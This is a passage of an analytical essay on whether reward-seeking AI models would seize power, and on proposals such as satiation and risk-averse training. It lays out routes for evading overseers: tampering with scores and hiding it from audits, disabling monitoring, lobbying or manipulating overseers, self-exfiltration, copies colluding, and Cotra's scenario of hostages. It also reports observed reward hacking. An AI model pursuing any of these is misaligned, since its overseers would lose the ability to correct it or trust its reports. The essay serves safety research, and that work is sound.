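Thorstad could fairly answer that an AI with broad moral concerns would object to the result of a takeover, not just to some of the routes. But for an AI without such concerns, the reply is strong. It is also hard to reconcile with Bales, because it makes takeover most likely for very powerful systems, where Bales thinks the motive is weakest. Both can be partly right, because a very powerful AI would risk little by taking over but might also gain little. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that as violent takeover becomes easier, its benefits over compromise can also shrink, so that even a small downside outweighs them. Whether the range has an upper edge depends on whether the risk or the gain shrinks faster, and nobody in this exchange shows that either must.

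### When the goal is reward

Thorstad's bank example loses most of its force when applied to a reward-seeking model instead of Bales's goal-driven AI, because a model driven only by its score has no separate attachment to fairness or the law. There is also no need to guess the model's goal by counting possible ones. But Thorstad's demand for an argument about degree still applies, since someone has to show that a high score requires power over all of humanity.

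A reward-seeking AI needs human labour less than an AI whose goal is to build something does. It needs people to maintain its computers, at least until machines can, and it needs graders only until it can produce the score without them.

The threat from humans changes more when the AI seeks reward. An AI that wanted to make steel would have little to fear from people who let it do so, but a reward-seeking model can lose reward through ordinary development work, such as when its overseers correct a faulty score or retrain it on a stricter grader. They do these things without any hostility, so it is much less plausible here that humans would be able to hurt the AI but not inclined to.

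On the other hand, a reward-seeking model has far less to protect, and protecting a score from a few overseers probably takes less ability than defeating everyone on Earth. The case for an empty range is therefore stronger for reward than for goals in general, but it depends heavily on whether the protection would hold once other people found out about it.

Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", which find most outcomes close to the best possible, from agents that are "hard to please", which find most outcomes close to the worst. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants power to protect itself against a few very bad outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent wants power to bring about the few it values. A model that already receives plenty of reward is more like the first kind. It would want to protect itself against losing its reward, and would have little interest in running civilisation.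 Tarsney also observes that an agent can have power in his sense without taking it from anyone else. If a group of friends would each happily accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the order. Overseers who were always willing to give a model its reward would be in a similar position, at least with respect to the score.

The objection about rival AI systems becomes more serious because the rival no longer has to be hostile or especially powerful. Developers regularly replace one model with a better one. A successor could take over the old model's work, and with it the chance to earn reward, or it could detect that the old model had been altering its score. A model that sought reward indefinitely would have reason to prevent this even if no human could ever outwit it, while a model concerned only with its present task would have no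 reason to resist a successor that arrived after the task was finished.

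## The view that human policy decides whether takeover is needed

A reward-seeking model has little to gain from a takeover if its overseers already give it nearly all the reward it wants. On this view, developers who treat the model better can raise the level of capability at which takeover becomes its best option.

The most detailed plan for doing this is in Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026). Under the policy, which Mallen calls satiation, developers give a model almost everything it wants that they can provide cheaply, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares a desire for reward to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble where food is easy to get.

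### Cheap and costly preferences

If a model wants a grader to score its work highly, its developers can arrange that at almost no cost. Another model might want training to reinforce what it did, which requires changing its weights. Developers could compute that change and keep it out of the model they deploy. Doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%, but that might hardly matter for research where most of the time is spent waiting for long experiments to finish.

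Other preferences are harder to satisfy. If an AI wants to influence the weights used for a company's most important work, developers can satisfy it only by giving it power over their future systems. An AI might also want to disable monitoring for its own sake, or want reward only as a step towards long-term power. Mallen also considers preferences hard to satisfy if outsiders can influence them from a distance, since developers don't control what happens far away or in the future.

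### Finding the right payment

Developers could simply ask a model what it wants, but it might not tell them. Mallen's procedure therefore relies on choices with real payouts:

1. Developers pick a task typical of the model's future work. They also fix a neutral outcome that the model will get if they catch it misbehaving, such as its average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training.
2. They choose a satiation fraction, such as 0.99. A higher fraction makes subversion less attractive but leaves less reward to offer for good work.
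3. They let the model choose between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well, and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
4. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. They repeat this on other tasks until they can predict the right payment for each kind.

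The guaranteed payment represents cooperation and the gamble represents subversion. A model that is indifferent between them values the payment at 99% of the best cheap outcome, counting the neutral outcome as zero. In deployment, developers make this payment after every task in which the model appears to cooperate, and add the small bonus for good performance. If a model prefers the gamble however large the guaranteed payment is, developers can offer it a lottery instead. Any cooperative work would earn a 99% chance of the maximum payment, excellent work would raise the chance to nearly 100%, and a model caught subverting control would get no chance.

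The procedure suits a model that cares only about its present task, because each task is then a separate experiment. If a model instead wants developers to store its weights forever, they can't honestly offer it the choice repeatedly, because they will either store the weights or not.

Mallen tried a rough version of this experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the essay. In one conversation, the model chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it did the task well. In another, it denied having hidden preferences and wouldn't choose. Mallen donated the $55, but the experiment showed almost nothing about the model's price. In the first conversation, Mallen mistakenly offered a donation at least as good as anything the gamble could pay. The denial is also hard to interpret, because a model that did want reward might hide this if it expected developers to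 disapprove.

### A different ending for Alex

In Mallen's retelling of Cotra's story, each time Magma catches and punishes Alex for subverting its control, for example by disabling a monitoring system to hide flaws in its work, Alex becomes more careful or more patient, until the staff see no misbehaviour. Magma never satisfies Alex's desire for reward, and Alex eventually becomes confident enough to take over.

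In the revised version, Magma credibly promises to meet any preferences Alex has that require few resources, then asks what they are. Alex answers truthfully because it expects to benefit. Suppose experiments show that Alex wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0. After each task, Magma computes an update from a reward of 1 but never applies it to the deployed model. It also adds a small bonus for good work. Magma withholds the reward only if it catches Alex undermining its control. Alex then keeps cooperating at capability levels where the original Alex would have rebelled.

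According to Mallen, a model whose unintended preferences all take few resources to satisfy will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds the satiation fraction multiplied by its confidence that developers will keep satisfying those preferences. With a satiation fraction of 0.99 and 90% confidence, its chance of success would have to exceed about 89%.

How far satiation moves the lower edge of the range depends on how much reward the model was already getting. Mallen assumes a large gap between what Alex wants and what it gets, so even modest odds of success would tempt it. But Alex is extremely good at pleasing its graders, and if it already earned 95% of the maximum reward, satiation could add very little. In the formula, the model's trust that developers will keep providing the reward matters as much as the amount they promise. A model that thought they were only 50% likely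 to do so would attempt a takeover once its chance of success reached roughly 50%, however much reward they promised.

### Paying almost the maximum

Cotra argued that training cannot improve a model that always gets the maximum reward. This does not rule out satiation, because training requires only that better work get more reward than worse work, and the difference can be small. If any cooperative work gets 99% of the maximum and excellent work gets the rest, Alex still has a reason to improve, but a takeover could gain it at most 1% of the maximum. Developers can also keep the reward they give the model separate from the reward they train on, as Magma does in the revised story.

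In theory, a model that wanted only reward would work just as hard for the last 1% as for the whole amount. Real models will probably have other drives too. Mallen imagines a model that used to keep trying after its code had failed the tests ten times. Once satiated, it might give up earlier because a drive to save effort now outweighs the small bonus. People who commented on drafts disagreed about this more than any other part of the proposal. Some couldn't see why satiation would make a model less useful, and others thought the loss of usefulness would almost certainly make the plan fail. Developers who saw their model become less useful would be tempted to hold back more of the reward, which would lower the satiation fraction and therefore the threshold for takeover.

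Developers might be able to restore the lost effort with a little training, by teaching the model to work as well with the deal as it does without it. The danger is something like hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to good fortune and stop being satisfied by it. A model trained to try very hard for the bonus might come to care much less about losing the guaranteed reward, and its concern about that loss was what made it safe.

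Mallen suggests that a loss of usefulness would at least be reassuring, since a model that won't work hard for a little more reward probably wouldn't take over the world for it either. That is reasonable while the model keeps receiving reward, but it may still resist if the reward is about to stop, just as someone who ignores a 1% bonus may fight hard to keep a salary.

Satiating a reward-seeking model could also improve some of its work. A model that still wants more reward has reason to do what developers ask when they control the reward and can check the work, but it may be less helpful when they can't check or when it can get reward some other way. In safety research that humans can't check, for example, it can get a high score for work that merely looks good. If the model also has some genuine inclination to help, developers might do best to give it the same reward however good the work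 looks.

### How satiation could fail

The model might have ambitious preferences that developers can't easily satisfy. Mallen gives the example of a model whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones would determine nearly everything the model does, although it would still be unusually reluctant to risk getting caught, since it would then lose what developers were giving it. Governments face the same problem when they feed people who fundamentally oppose them, because people who don't have to search for food have more time to organise a rebellion. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of a model's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to establish than that some of them are.

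Developers might be able to influence this in training. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, where flawed rewards are likely to teach a model to cheat, developers should try to make the cheating come from a harmless desire for a high score, which the developers can satisfy later. The evidence is still limited. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* found that the method did not reduce cheating unless the model had some preparatory training.

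A model might also be very confident that it could win. This confidence could be mistaken, since current models often attempt problems too hard for them to solve reliably in one go. Mallen's experiments might not reveal such overconfidence, because they use gambles with stated odds. A model could respond sensibly to a stated 1% risk and still badly underestimate the chance that its own plan would fail.

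The model might also not believe the promise. Developers control most of what it sees, so it has reason to doubt even its memories of past payments. It might also expect payments to end once developers no longer need its trust. In a later essay for Redwood Research, Mallen finds it hard to imagine that models which care about long-term reward would trust humans to respect their interests once humans have built far more powerful systems. If Mallen is right, such models could become less confident of being paid as their chance of a successful takeover rises.

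Even if a model fully trusts the promise, the threshold can't rise above the satiation fraction, and a capable enough model's chance of success could still exceed that fraction. Mallen accepts that satiation won't restrain AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity, and thinks such systems probably wouldn't stay under human control unless they were mostly aligned. Satiation therefore raises the lower edge of the capability range but doesn't remove it. That could still be valuable, because a satiated model too weak to take over might do much of the safety research that developers need before they build a stronger one.

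According to the later Redwood Research essay, a rival human group or a more ambitious AI could also promise a model reward in return for helping to disempower its developers. Such a promise would be credible if the rival looked likely to win, because keeping it would take so few resources. A model that already gets nearly all the reward it seeks is harder to recruit, but one that developers have kept short of reward could join a takeover attempt well before it could take over alone.

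### Trade instead of force

Satiation is a kind of trade, and Bales gives more general reasons why AI systems might prefer trade to force. Wars harm even the winner, and buying another country's labour is often cheaper than taking it by force. Trade can also make war less likely, because a war would interrupt it. An AI that attacked humans would have to expect them to retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems were competing for power, humans might also ally with some of them against others. Retaliation lowers an attacker's chance of success and trade makes peace more valuable, so both raise the lower edge of the capability range.

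However, they may not work equally well in the same conditions. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trading with many countries can make war more likely, because each partner becomes easier to replace. If AI is similar, a world with many advanced systems would offer humans more allies but give each system less reason to stay at peace with humans.

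Compromise is more attractive if AI progress is gradual, because there could then be a long period in which AI systems were strong enough to bargain but too weak to defeat everyone else, including other AI systems. An AI could grow rich in that period by selling its work, and it would have reason to support laws that protect property, since a stronger system might otherwise rob it. The main objection is that an AI might obey the law only until it could safely break it, gathering money and trust in the meantime. AI systems might also seize control together, under the kind of binding contract that Bales describes, before any of them could do so alone.

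Peaceful trade can also be a way to gain power. Bales notes that critics accuse the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank, and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to control weaker countries. An AI could use trade with humans in a similar way, so humans might gradually lose control even without a violent takeover.

The most valuable thing humans can offer a reward-seeking model is probably the reward itself, so they would lose most of their bargaining power once the model could produce reward without them.

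### Models that prefer a safe payment

Some models would want far more than developers could give them. Suppose a model wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and values each extra one as much as the last. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from trying. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training models to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. Such a model would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

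Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which a model's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is. In their main example, a model with wealth of w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). This approaches 1 as wealth grows but never reaches it, so even owning the whole universe would give the model a utility below 1.

If a takeover has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves the model with nothing, attempting it has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the model is only 51% confident that humans will pay what they promise, the promised payment needs a utility of just over 0.98 to make cooperation better, and about $394 is enough. Paid out over time to a model that discounts future money at 10% a year, this comes to around 10 cents a day. A model that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day,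 which could still be affordable for the work of a very capable system.

The condition for cooperation is almost the same as Mallen's. As long as the model thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, some affordable sum will usually be enough for it to cooperate. Outsiders would find it hard to outbid the developers, since the model in the example would rather have a 51% chance of $394 from its developers than a 50% chance of the universe from somebody else.

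Developers could try to save money by making a model risk-averse about points, a score they control, and then giving it points instead of money. Thornley and MacAskill advise against this because a model that cares about points may also care about something else, such as paperclips, and might take over to get more of it. They expect that teaching a model to be cautious about money or computing power would also influence its attitude to whatever else it wants, because these resources help with almost any goal. A model that wanted only reward would be content with points, but probably no developer can be sure of having such a model, so risk aversion about money or computing power gives extra protection.

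Like satiation, risk aversion stops working for a model that is almost certain its takeover would succeed. But the main objection is that caution about small gambles may not carry over to an opportunity to take over the world, because developers can't safely include such an opportunity in training. Thornley and MacAskill report that, in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to questions about astronomically large sums.

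Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if they could always read one. Then they told the models to imagine having their own bank account and offered them gambles. In one, the cautious choice was an 86% chance of $28,000 and the alternative was a 78% chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if either gamble failed. Google's two Gemma models ended up about as cautious as they were when they could read the description, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less.

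When the form of the questions changed, the best Qwen versions chose as intended at least 90% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles close to the point where it should have been indifferent. Too much caution is also dangerous, because a model that cares too much about certainty might steal a small sum it was sure to get away with instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

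These results make it plausible that developers can change a model's attitude to risk, but every question was hypothetical, and choosing between imaginary bank balances is very different from deciding whether to seize power. A schemer could also give cautious answers in training and then take risks once it had a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the training would fail on such a model, but they think risk aversion is easier to achieve than full alignment, since a model with the wrong goals can still be safe if it is cautious enough about pursuing them.

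## What the model wants, and for how long

Developers can keep a model well supplied with reward only if they know what the model counts as reward and how far into the future it cares about getting it. A model that wants a high number in a file needs far less power than one that wants people to keep admiring its work. A model that cares only about the next hour has far less time to seize power than one that cares about the next century. Researchers who disagree about takeover often have in mind models that want different things or care about different lengths of time.

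### Three meanings of "maximise reward"

Cotra acknowledges that "maximise reward" is ambiguous, and considers three things Alex might want. It might care about the number that ends up in Magma's records for an episode, about certain people entering a high number, or about certain people believing that it is doing a good job. She expects that, once Alex is powerful enough, seizing control would be its best strategy on most interpretations. But what it would have to control differs greatly between interpretations.

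If Alex cares about the recorded number, it needs control of the file that stores it. Once it has seized the datacentre and edited the file, it has to hold off humans only while they could still change the number and Alex would still care. That might be a few hours if Alex stops caring when the episode ends, but it would be forever if Alex wants the number to stay high permanently.

If Alex cares about people entering the number, editing the file achieves nothing, because nobody has entered anything. Alex needs the right people to be alive and willing to type, so in Cotra's scenario it takes them hostage. Bribery or blackmail might also work, and would attract less attention than taking hostages. These methods require power over only a few people. Alex would need power over everyone else only if it expected them to attempt a rescue that it couldn't otherwise stop.

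The belief interpretation requires the most from Alex. Alex could invent logs and bug reports until Magma's staff were living in a staged world, as in *The Truman Show*. It could also manipulate their minds directly. Cotra's list of methods includes drugs, indoctrination, brain surgery and killing people who are harder to fool. If only a few managers' opinions count, forged records might be enough. If everybody's opinion counts permanently, Alex has to control anything that might reveal the truth to anybody. People would then be unable to shape events against Alex, so they would already have lost power whether or not they noticed. But honest work is also most useful to Alex under this interpretation, because the easiest way to make people believe it has done good work is often to do it.

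There is a little evidence about which of these is closest to what current models pursue. Bronson Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, agrees that the grader in models' reasoning isn't an actual human who claps or frowns, and adds that it doesn't seem to be any other human authority either. In many coding tasks, models reason about a literal grader and look for it. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden file called grader.py checked for it.

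Programs grade most coding tasks. A program's grade is much closer to a recorded number than to a human opinion, and people affect it mainly by interfering with it. A model trained on human ratings of its conversations might learn to seek something different.

### One episode or many

Suppose a model has an hour to fix some software, and a set of tests scores the result. A model that wants only on-episode reward cares about this score but not about anything that happens after it is final, including its own shutdown. A model that wants beyond-episode reward also cares about tomorrow's scores, all of which it would lose if it were shut down tonight. During the hour, both models will usually do whatever satisfies the tests.

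An hour is very little time to disempower humanity. The model would have to escape its computer, gain control of other systems and defeat whoever responded, all before the tests ran. The effort would also take time away from the software. And the model couldn't spread the work over many episodes, because a model that doesn't care about later episodes won't give up any reward in the current one to prepare for them. For the same reason, such a model is less likely to sabotage safety work on future systems.

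Episodes can be much longer than this. If a developer has a model run a company for a year and scores it on the final profit, even a model that cares only about the present episode has a year in which it can act and people could interfere.

Copies of one model may also want different things. Copies of an AI that wants paperclips can all work towards the same paperclips, whereas each copy of an on-episode reward-seeking model wants reward for its own episode. Redwood Research expects that one copy would report another if this earned it reward, so it thinks developers could use such models to monitor each other.

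Cotra, by contrast, writes of an "Alex civilization" that seizes control together. Copies of one model have the same weights and tend to reason in the same way, so either a great many of them would report a plot or hardly any would. If they instead decided independently, and a plot needed 1,000 copies to stay silent when each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be under 1%.

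### When nobody is grading

Cotra assumes that Magma keeps training Alex after deployment, so Alex always has a score to maximise. Other deployed models may do a lot of work that no grader scores. Højmark and colleagues point out that the grader's approval is undefined for such work, so wanting it no longer determines what the model should do.

The model might keep acting as if it were being graded. Suppose it thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that developers will use a conversation for training, and that it can get reward only if they do. Its best ordinary option is then to do whatever would score well if the conversation were used, so it behaves exactly as it did in training. This roughly fits Schoen's description of current models, which seem to reason about the likely graders for a kind of task and don't strictly distinguish graded from ungraded work.

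However, a model that counts ungraded work as zero reward has a motive to get its work graded. Perfect cooperation earns it an expected one-thousandth of the maximum reward, and it could get nearly all of the rest by tampering with the system that selects conversations for training. That would be a serious security breach, but it wouldn't require power over humanity. A model that regarded ungraded work as irrelevant would have no such motive, and it isn't obvious how developers could tell which kind of model they had. Satiation would remove the difference, because developers would compute a reward after every task.

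The model might also start to reflect on what it really wants. Redwood Research suggests that this could happen when seeking reward stops making sense, and that the reflection could go in unpredictable directions. Cotra compares this to human evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness and left them wanting companionship, money and prestige. She thinks a model with similarly mixed desires would still want to escape human control. This possibility is the hardest to guard against with promises of reward, because the model would no longer want reward.

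### Narrow goals and fitness-seekers

Bales distinguishes more generally between broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale, and narrowly scoped ones. A stock-trading system has a broad goal if it tries to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. It has a narrow goal if it tries to give advice, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade.

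Bales argues that a system with a broad goal might treat even minor human interference as a threat, and might want to direct all of civilisation's resources towards that goal. A system with a narrow goal would care little about the shape of civilisation, and probably wouldn't need to control all of it to stop humans from interfering. He regards whether AI systems will have broad or narrow goals as an open empirical question.

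In a footnote, Bales says he doesn't count a goal as narrow if the system cares about minuscule increases in the chance of achieving it, even if the goal is small in time and scale. On-episode reward is therefore not automatically a narrow goal. A model might care about nothing beyond the next hour and still go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of a perfect score from 99.99% to 99.999%.

Training might also teach a model to want something other than a high score for the episode. In an essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, and calls models with such motives fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker might, for example, want training to reinforce each individual action, whatever happens in the rest of the episode, or want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. An earlier Redwood Research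 essay argues that reward-seekers have no special status within this family, and that real models will probably have blurrier motives than these idealised types.

The need for takeover differs across the family. A model that wants reinforcement for a single action has even less opportunity to take over than one that wants reward for a whole task. A model that wants to be the one doing the work throughout deployment has to avoid being replaced during that time. Mallen calls this a deployment influence-seeker and thinks it comes closest to scheming. It might hide the misbehaviour of other copies, in case developers would respond by withdrawing or retraining every copy. It is also harder to satisfy, since developers would have to keep giving it important work after they had built something better. Even so, Mallen doubts that its goal is clearly ambitious enough to motivate disempowering all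 of humanity.

### Force as the more reliable option

Mallen nevertheless expects sufficiently capable fitness-seekers to disempower humans if they remain fitness-seekers. The essay calls the mechanism "outcome enforcement", in which force eventually becomes a more reliable way for the model to get what it wants than depending on humans, however little it wants.

For a model that wants reward indefinitely, this is close to Cotra's argument about human error. Both arguments depend on whether the remaining risk from humans is larger than the risk of fighting them.

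The argument is much weaker for a model that cares only about reward in the present episode. Such a model could try to disempower humans to secure its reward, but it can usually get the reward without doing so, and the attempt would tend to put the reward at risk. Most humans don't know about the task, and those who do can interfere only until the episode ends. The model has no reason to care what humans might do after that.

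Outcome enforcement is more plausible if the model expects a bad score anyway. A model that is about to fail an impossible task has almost nothing to lose by trying something drastic, and Mallen expects myopic reward-seekers to make brazen attempts to rescue a failing episode. But changing the test or the score would be enough to rescue the episode, and defeating humanity is a very indirect way to change either.

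Takeover is also more plausible if it requires hardly any time or effort. A vastly superhuman model might be able to disempower everyone within an hour, at less risk than relying on an erratic grader. It could have reason to do this even if it cared only about that hour. But a model that could defeat humanity in an hour could presumably secure one score in a minute, so the argument needs a reason why the quicker method would be less reliable.

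Mallen thinks that if no single copy has time to take over, selfish copies would probably find a way to pool their efforts. A coalition could promise to set every member's past score to the maximum after it wins. This might persuade a copy that cares about its recorded score, no matter when it is written, but it wouldn't persuade a copy that cares about the reward used in training unless the coalition won before the training update. Developers could offer a guaranteed reward to any copy that reported the others, and the coalition would find that offer hard to match until it was close to winning.

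Developers might unintentionally lengthen the period that a model cares about. Mallen observes that fitness-seekers are often too myopic to care about getting caught eventually, at least until developers train them to care by penalising misbehaviour retroactively. If developers routinely revise scores three months later, a model that wants a high final score has to care about what happens during those three months. The penalties make cheating less attractive, but they also give the model a reason to influence what its developers discover and how they respond. This trade-off is a problem for anyone who hopes to make reward-seeking models safe by keeping their episodes short.

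A modest goal might not stay modest, either. Mallen worries that one copy could pick up an ambitious long-term goal during deployment, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or other contact. It might need to arise only once. Mallen's example of such spread is Grok, the chatbot on X, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". That shows an odd trait can spread among copies, but a nickname is very different from a plan that lasts for years. Still, the spread of an ambitious goal seems a more likely route to takeover than outcome enforcement by a model that cares about nothing beyond a short task.

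### What the experiments measured

The broken-promise test on o3 was part of a larger study. For the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run and looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This time, the invented documents described two authorities with opposite preferences. The authorities were drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to think about it when choosing quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions of preference.

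The conflict between authorities is important to the design. In earlier attempts, Højmark and colleagues taught a model only one authority's preference, and it guessed that others would agree. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. A model that follows the grader's preference may therefore only be using it to guess what users want, unless it has learned that users want the opposite.

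The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late versions of o3, whichever authority was on the other side. Results changed much less when the grader wasn't involved, which counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The rise was clear on short programming problems and on the task with the promise, but smaller and less certain on two other groups of tasks. In a separate test of honesty, where a model could falsify a regulatory report, the late version again responded far more than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

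Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. They measured how much more often a model used a style when it believed the grader preferred that style than when it believed the grader preferred the alternative. On short problems, the average difference for one style choice was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

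The effect may not be universal. The LessWrong user vigji (2026) failed to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This is useful evidence against treating o3 as typical, but it isn't decisive. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the set-up didn't suit it.

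None of these tests shows how far into the future a model wants reward. They mostly used short programming tasks. A model that wanted only a high score on its current task would side with the grader, but so would a model that wanted high scores for the next thousand years, or a schemer trying to avoid retraining.

Another approach is to work out which traits training makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. Van der Weij and colleagues hope these measurements will help researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This makes sense because working out what the grader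 rewards can help in every task, unlike a trick that only works in one. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the argument mathematically. In that model, enough variety in training allowed reward-seeking reasoning to dominate by the end, even when it was very unlikely at the start.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. With reward in place of fitness, its simplest form is:

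change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 30% of a model's answers show some trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.6. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.042, and the average reward is 0.66. One round of selection raises the trait's share by about 6 percentage points, to 36%. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In the paper's toy experiment, a hidden measure of quality determined the reward, but a trait that was only correlated with quality also spread.

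This reasoning suggests that training may do little to determine how far ahead a model looks. If a model that wants on-episode reward and a model that wants beyond-episode reward earn the same score in every episode, the covariance is zero and selection favours neither. Training would tend to remove a desire for future reward that led a model to give up reward in the current episode, but not one that never interfered with its current work, which is the kind developers would find hardest to notice. A long time span could even spread if it accompanied something useful, such as skill at planning large projects. Finding out whether this happens would require measuring the time span itself, and neither the tests on o3 nor the prediction about varied training provides that measurement.

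To test whether a model will give up reward now for reward later, researchers could use invented documents to teach one copy that notes left in a shared folder will raise its scores in later episodes, and teach another copy that nobody will ever read the notes. Writing the notes would take time and slightly lower the present score. The documents would also have to say that developers disapprove of the notes, since otherwise a model might write them just to be helpful. If the first copy wrote more notes than the second, it would be making that trade.

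Researchers could then change the delay from one episode to a thousand, or have the notes benefit a different model. They could also repeat the test on early and late versions from one training run to see whether reinforcement learning makes models look further ahead. A third copy could learn that the notes would give later copies more influence over the company's computers but no higher scores. That should interest a schemer more than a model that wants reward for its own sake. A positive result would be easier to trust than a negative one, because a model that wanted reward for years to come would have good reason to hide this in anything resembling a test.

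## Whether reward can be secured while humans stay in power

Even a model that wants reward for years to come might not need to disempower anyone, because it could try to secure that reward by less conspicuous means. If one of these becomes a better option than attempting a takeover as the model grows more capable, the capability range has an upper limit.

### Options between obedience and takeover

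The simplest option is for the model to alter its score. It needs access to the computer that stores the score, and it probably needs to hide the change. Bengio and colleagues note that tampering may not be enough if the operators notice it. An audit, a backup or a second grader could expose the tampering. Poor work could also expose it if the scores were perfect, so the model would have to keep doing its job reasonably well. Greater capability makes tampering easier to hide, but developers also use AI to check AI. The model's protection therefore depends on staying more capable than whatever checks it, and a successor could end that lead.

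Developers could try to make tampering useless. The essay *Reward button alignment*, about an AI that wants people to press a button, quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Operators would reward the AI with secret keys, which they would generate before building it and destroy if it tried to seize them. The AI couldn't forge a key, so editing a file wouldn't get it any reward. According to the essay, this is only slightly better than a button on a wall. The scheme could also backfire with a model capable enough to take the keys before anyone destroyed them, because the model could no longer secure reward quietly but could still do so through violence.

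A model could instead influence the people who decide its reward. It would need to understand people well and have enough contact with them to persuade or mislead them. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a simple simulation of an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. People learn more about global warming and want to change the agent's objective to penalise making new petrol cars, but the agent can spend some of its resources on lobbying to delay the change. If its lobbying power is high enough, they never make it. The simulation shows how an agent could protect its objective while people keep full access to the controls, but it can't show how persuasive a real AI would be, because the experimenter sets lobbying power by hand.

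New staff, an outside investigation or a change in the law could end this kind of influence. A more capable model would presumably be more persuasive, but it would have to win over each new person with authority over it.

The model could also become so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, but this would protect it only while it stayed much better than the alternatives. Being indispensable also protects the model better than it protects the reward, because a company can keep a model running and still grade it more strictly. To prevent that, the model might have to refuse to work unless it was graded well, as a star employee might insist on high pay.

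Finally, a model could leave its developer by copying itself to computers that the developer doesn't control. It would need to get past the developer's security and then find its own hardware and electricity. The developer might catch it during the escape, and other companies or governments might find it later. A more capable model could more easily escape and survive on its own. But escape is less useful to a reward-seeking model than to an AI with plans of its own, because the copy would no longer have the grader that gives it reward. Escape helps only if the copy can set its own reward or somehow protect the original's.

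### The price of human override

An AI would weigh each of these options against both obedience and takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares only obedience and takeover. In its model, an agent earns one unit of reward per time step. If it obeys, there is a fixed chance at each step that people will shut it down permanently. If it takes over, it is certain to succeed and can never be shut down, but it gives up the present step's reward and loses some more in the fight. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Obeying is then worth about 50 units and taking over is worth 99 minus the loss from the fight, so the agent takes over if that loss is less than about 49 units.

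The result of this comparison can reverse if the agent can also reduce its chance of shutdown without fighting. If it could cut that chance to 0.1% a step, staying under human control would be worth about 91 units, and a takeover would be worthwhile only if it meant giving up less than about 8. At 0.01%, staying would be worth slightly more than a takeover that meant giving up nothing. However, this depends heavily on how much the agent discounts future reward. If it discounted each step by only 0.01%, a 0.01% chance of shutdown would halve the value of staying, and the agent would give up nearly 5,000 units to remove that chance.

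Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives the agent more choices. Clark treats the human power to override an AI as a cost to any goal that takes time to achieve. If people have a 10% chance of overriding the agent, and an override would cost it half of what it wants, the expected cost is 5%. The agent can accept this cost, which Clark calls compliance. It can become indispensable, so that people have less reason to intervene. It can influence them in other ways. Or it can remove their ability to intervene at all. Clark compares each alternative with compliance:

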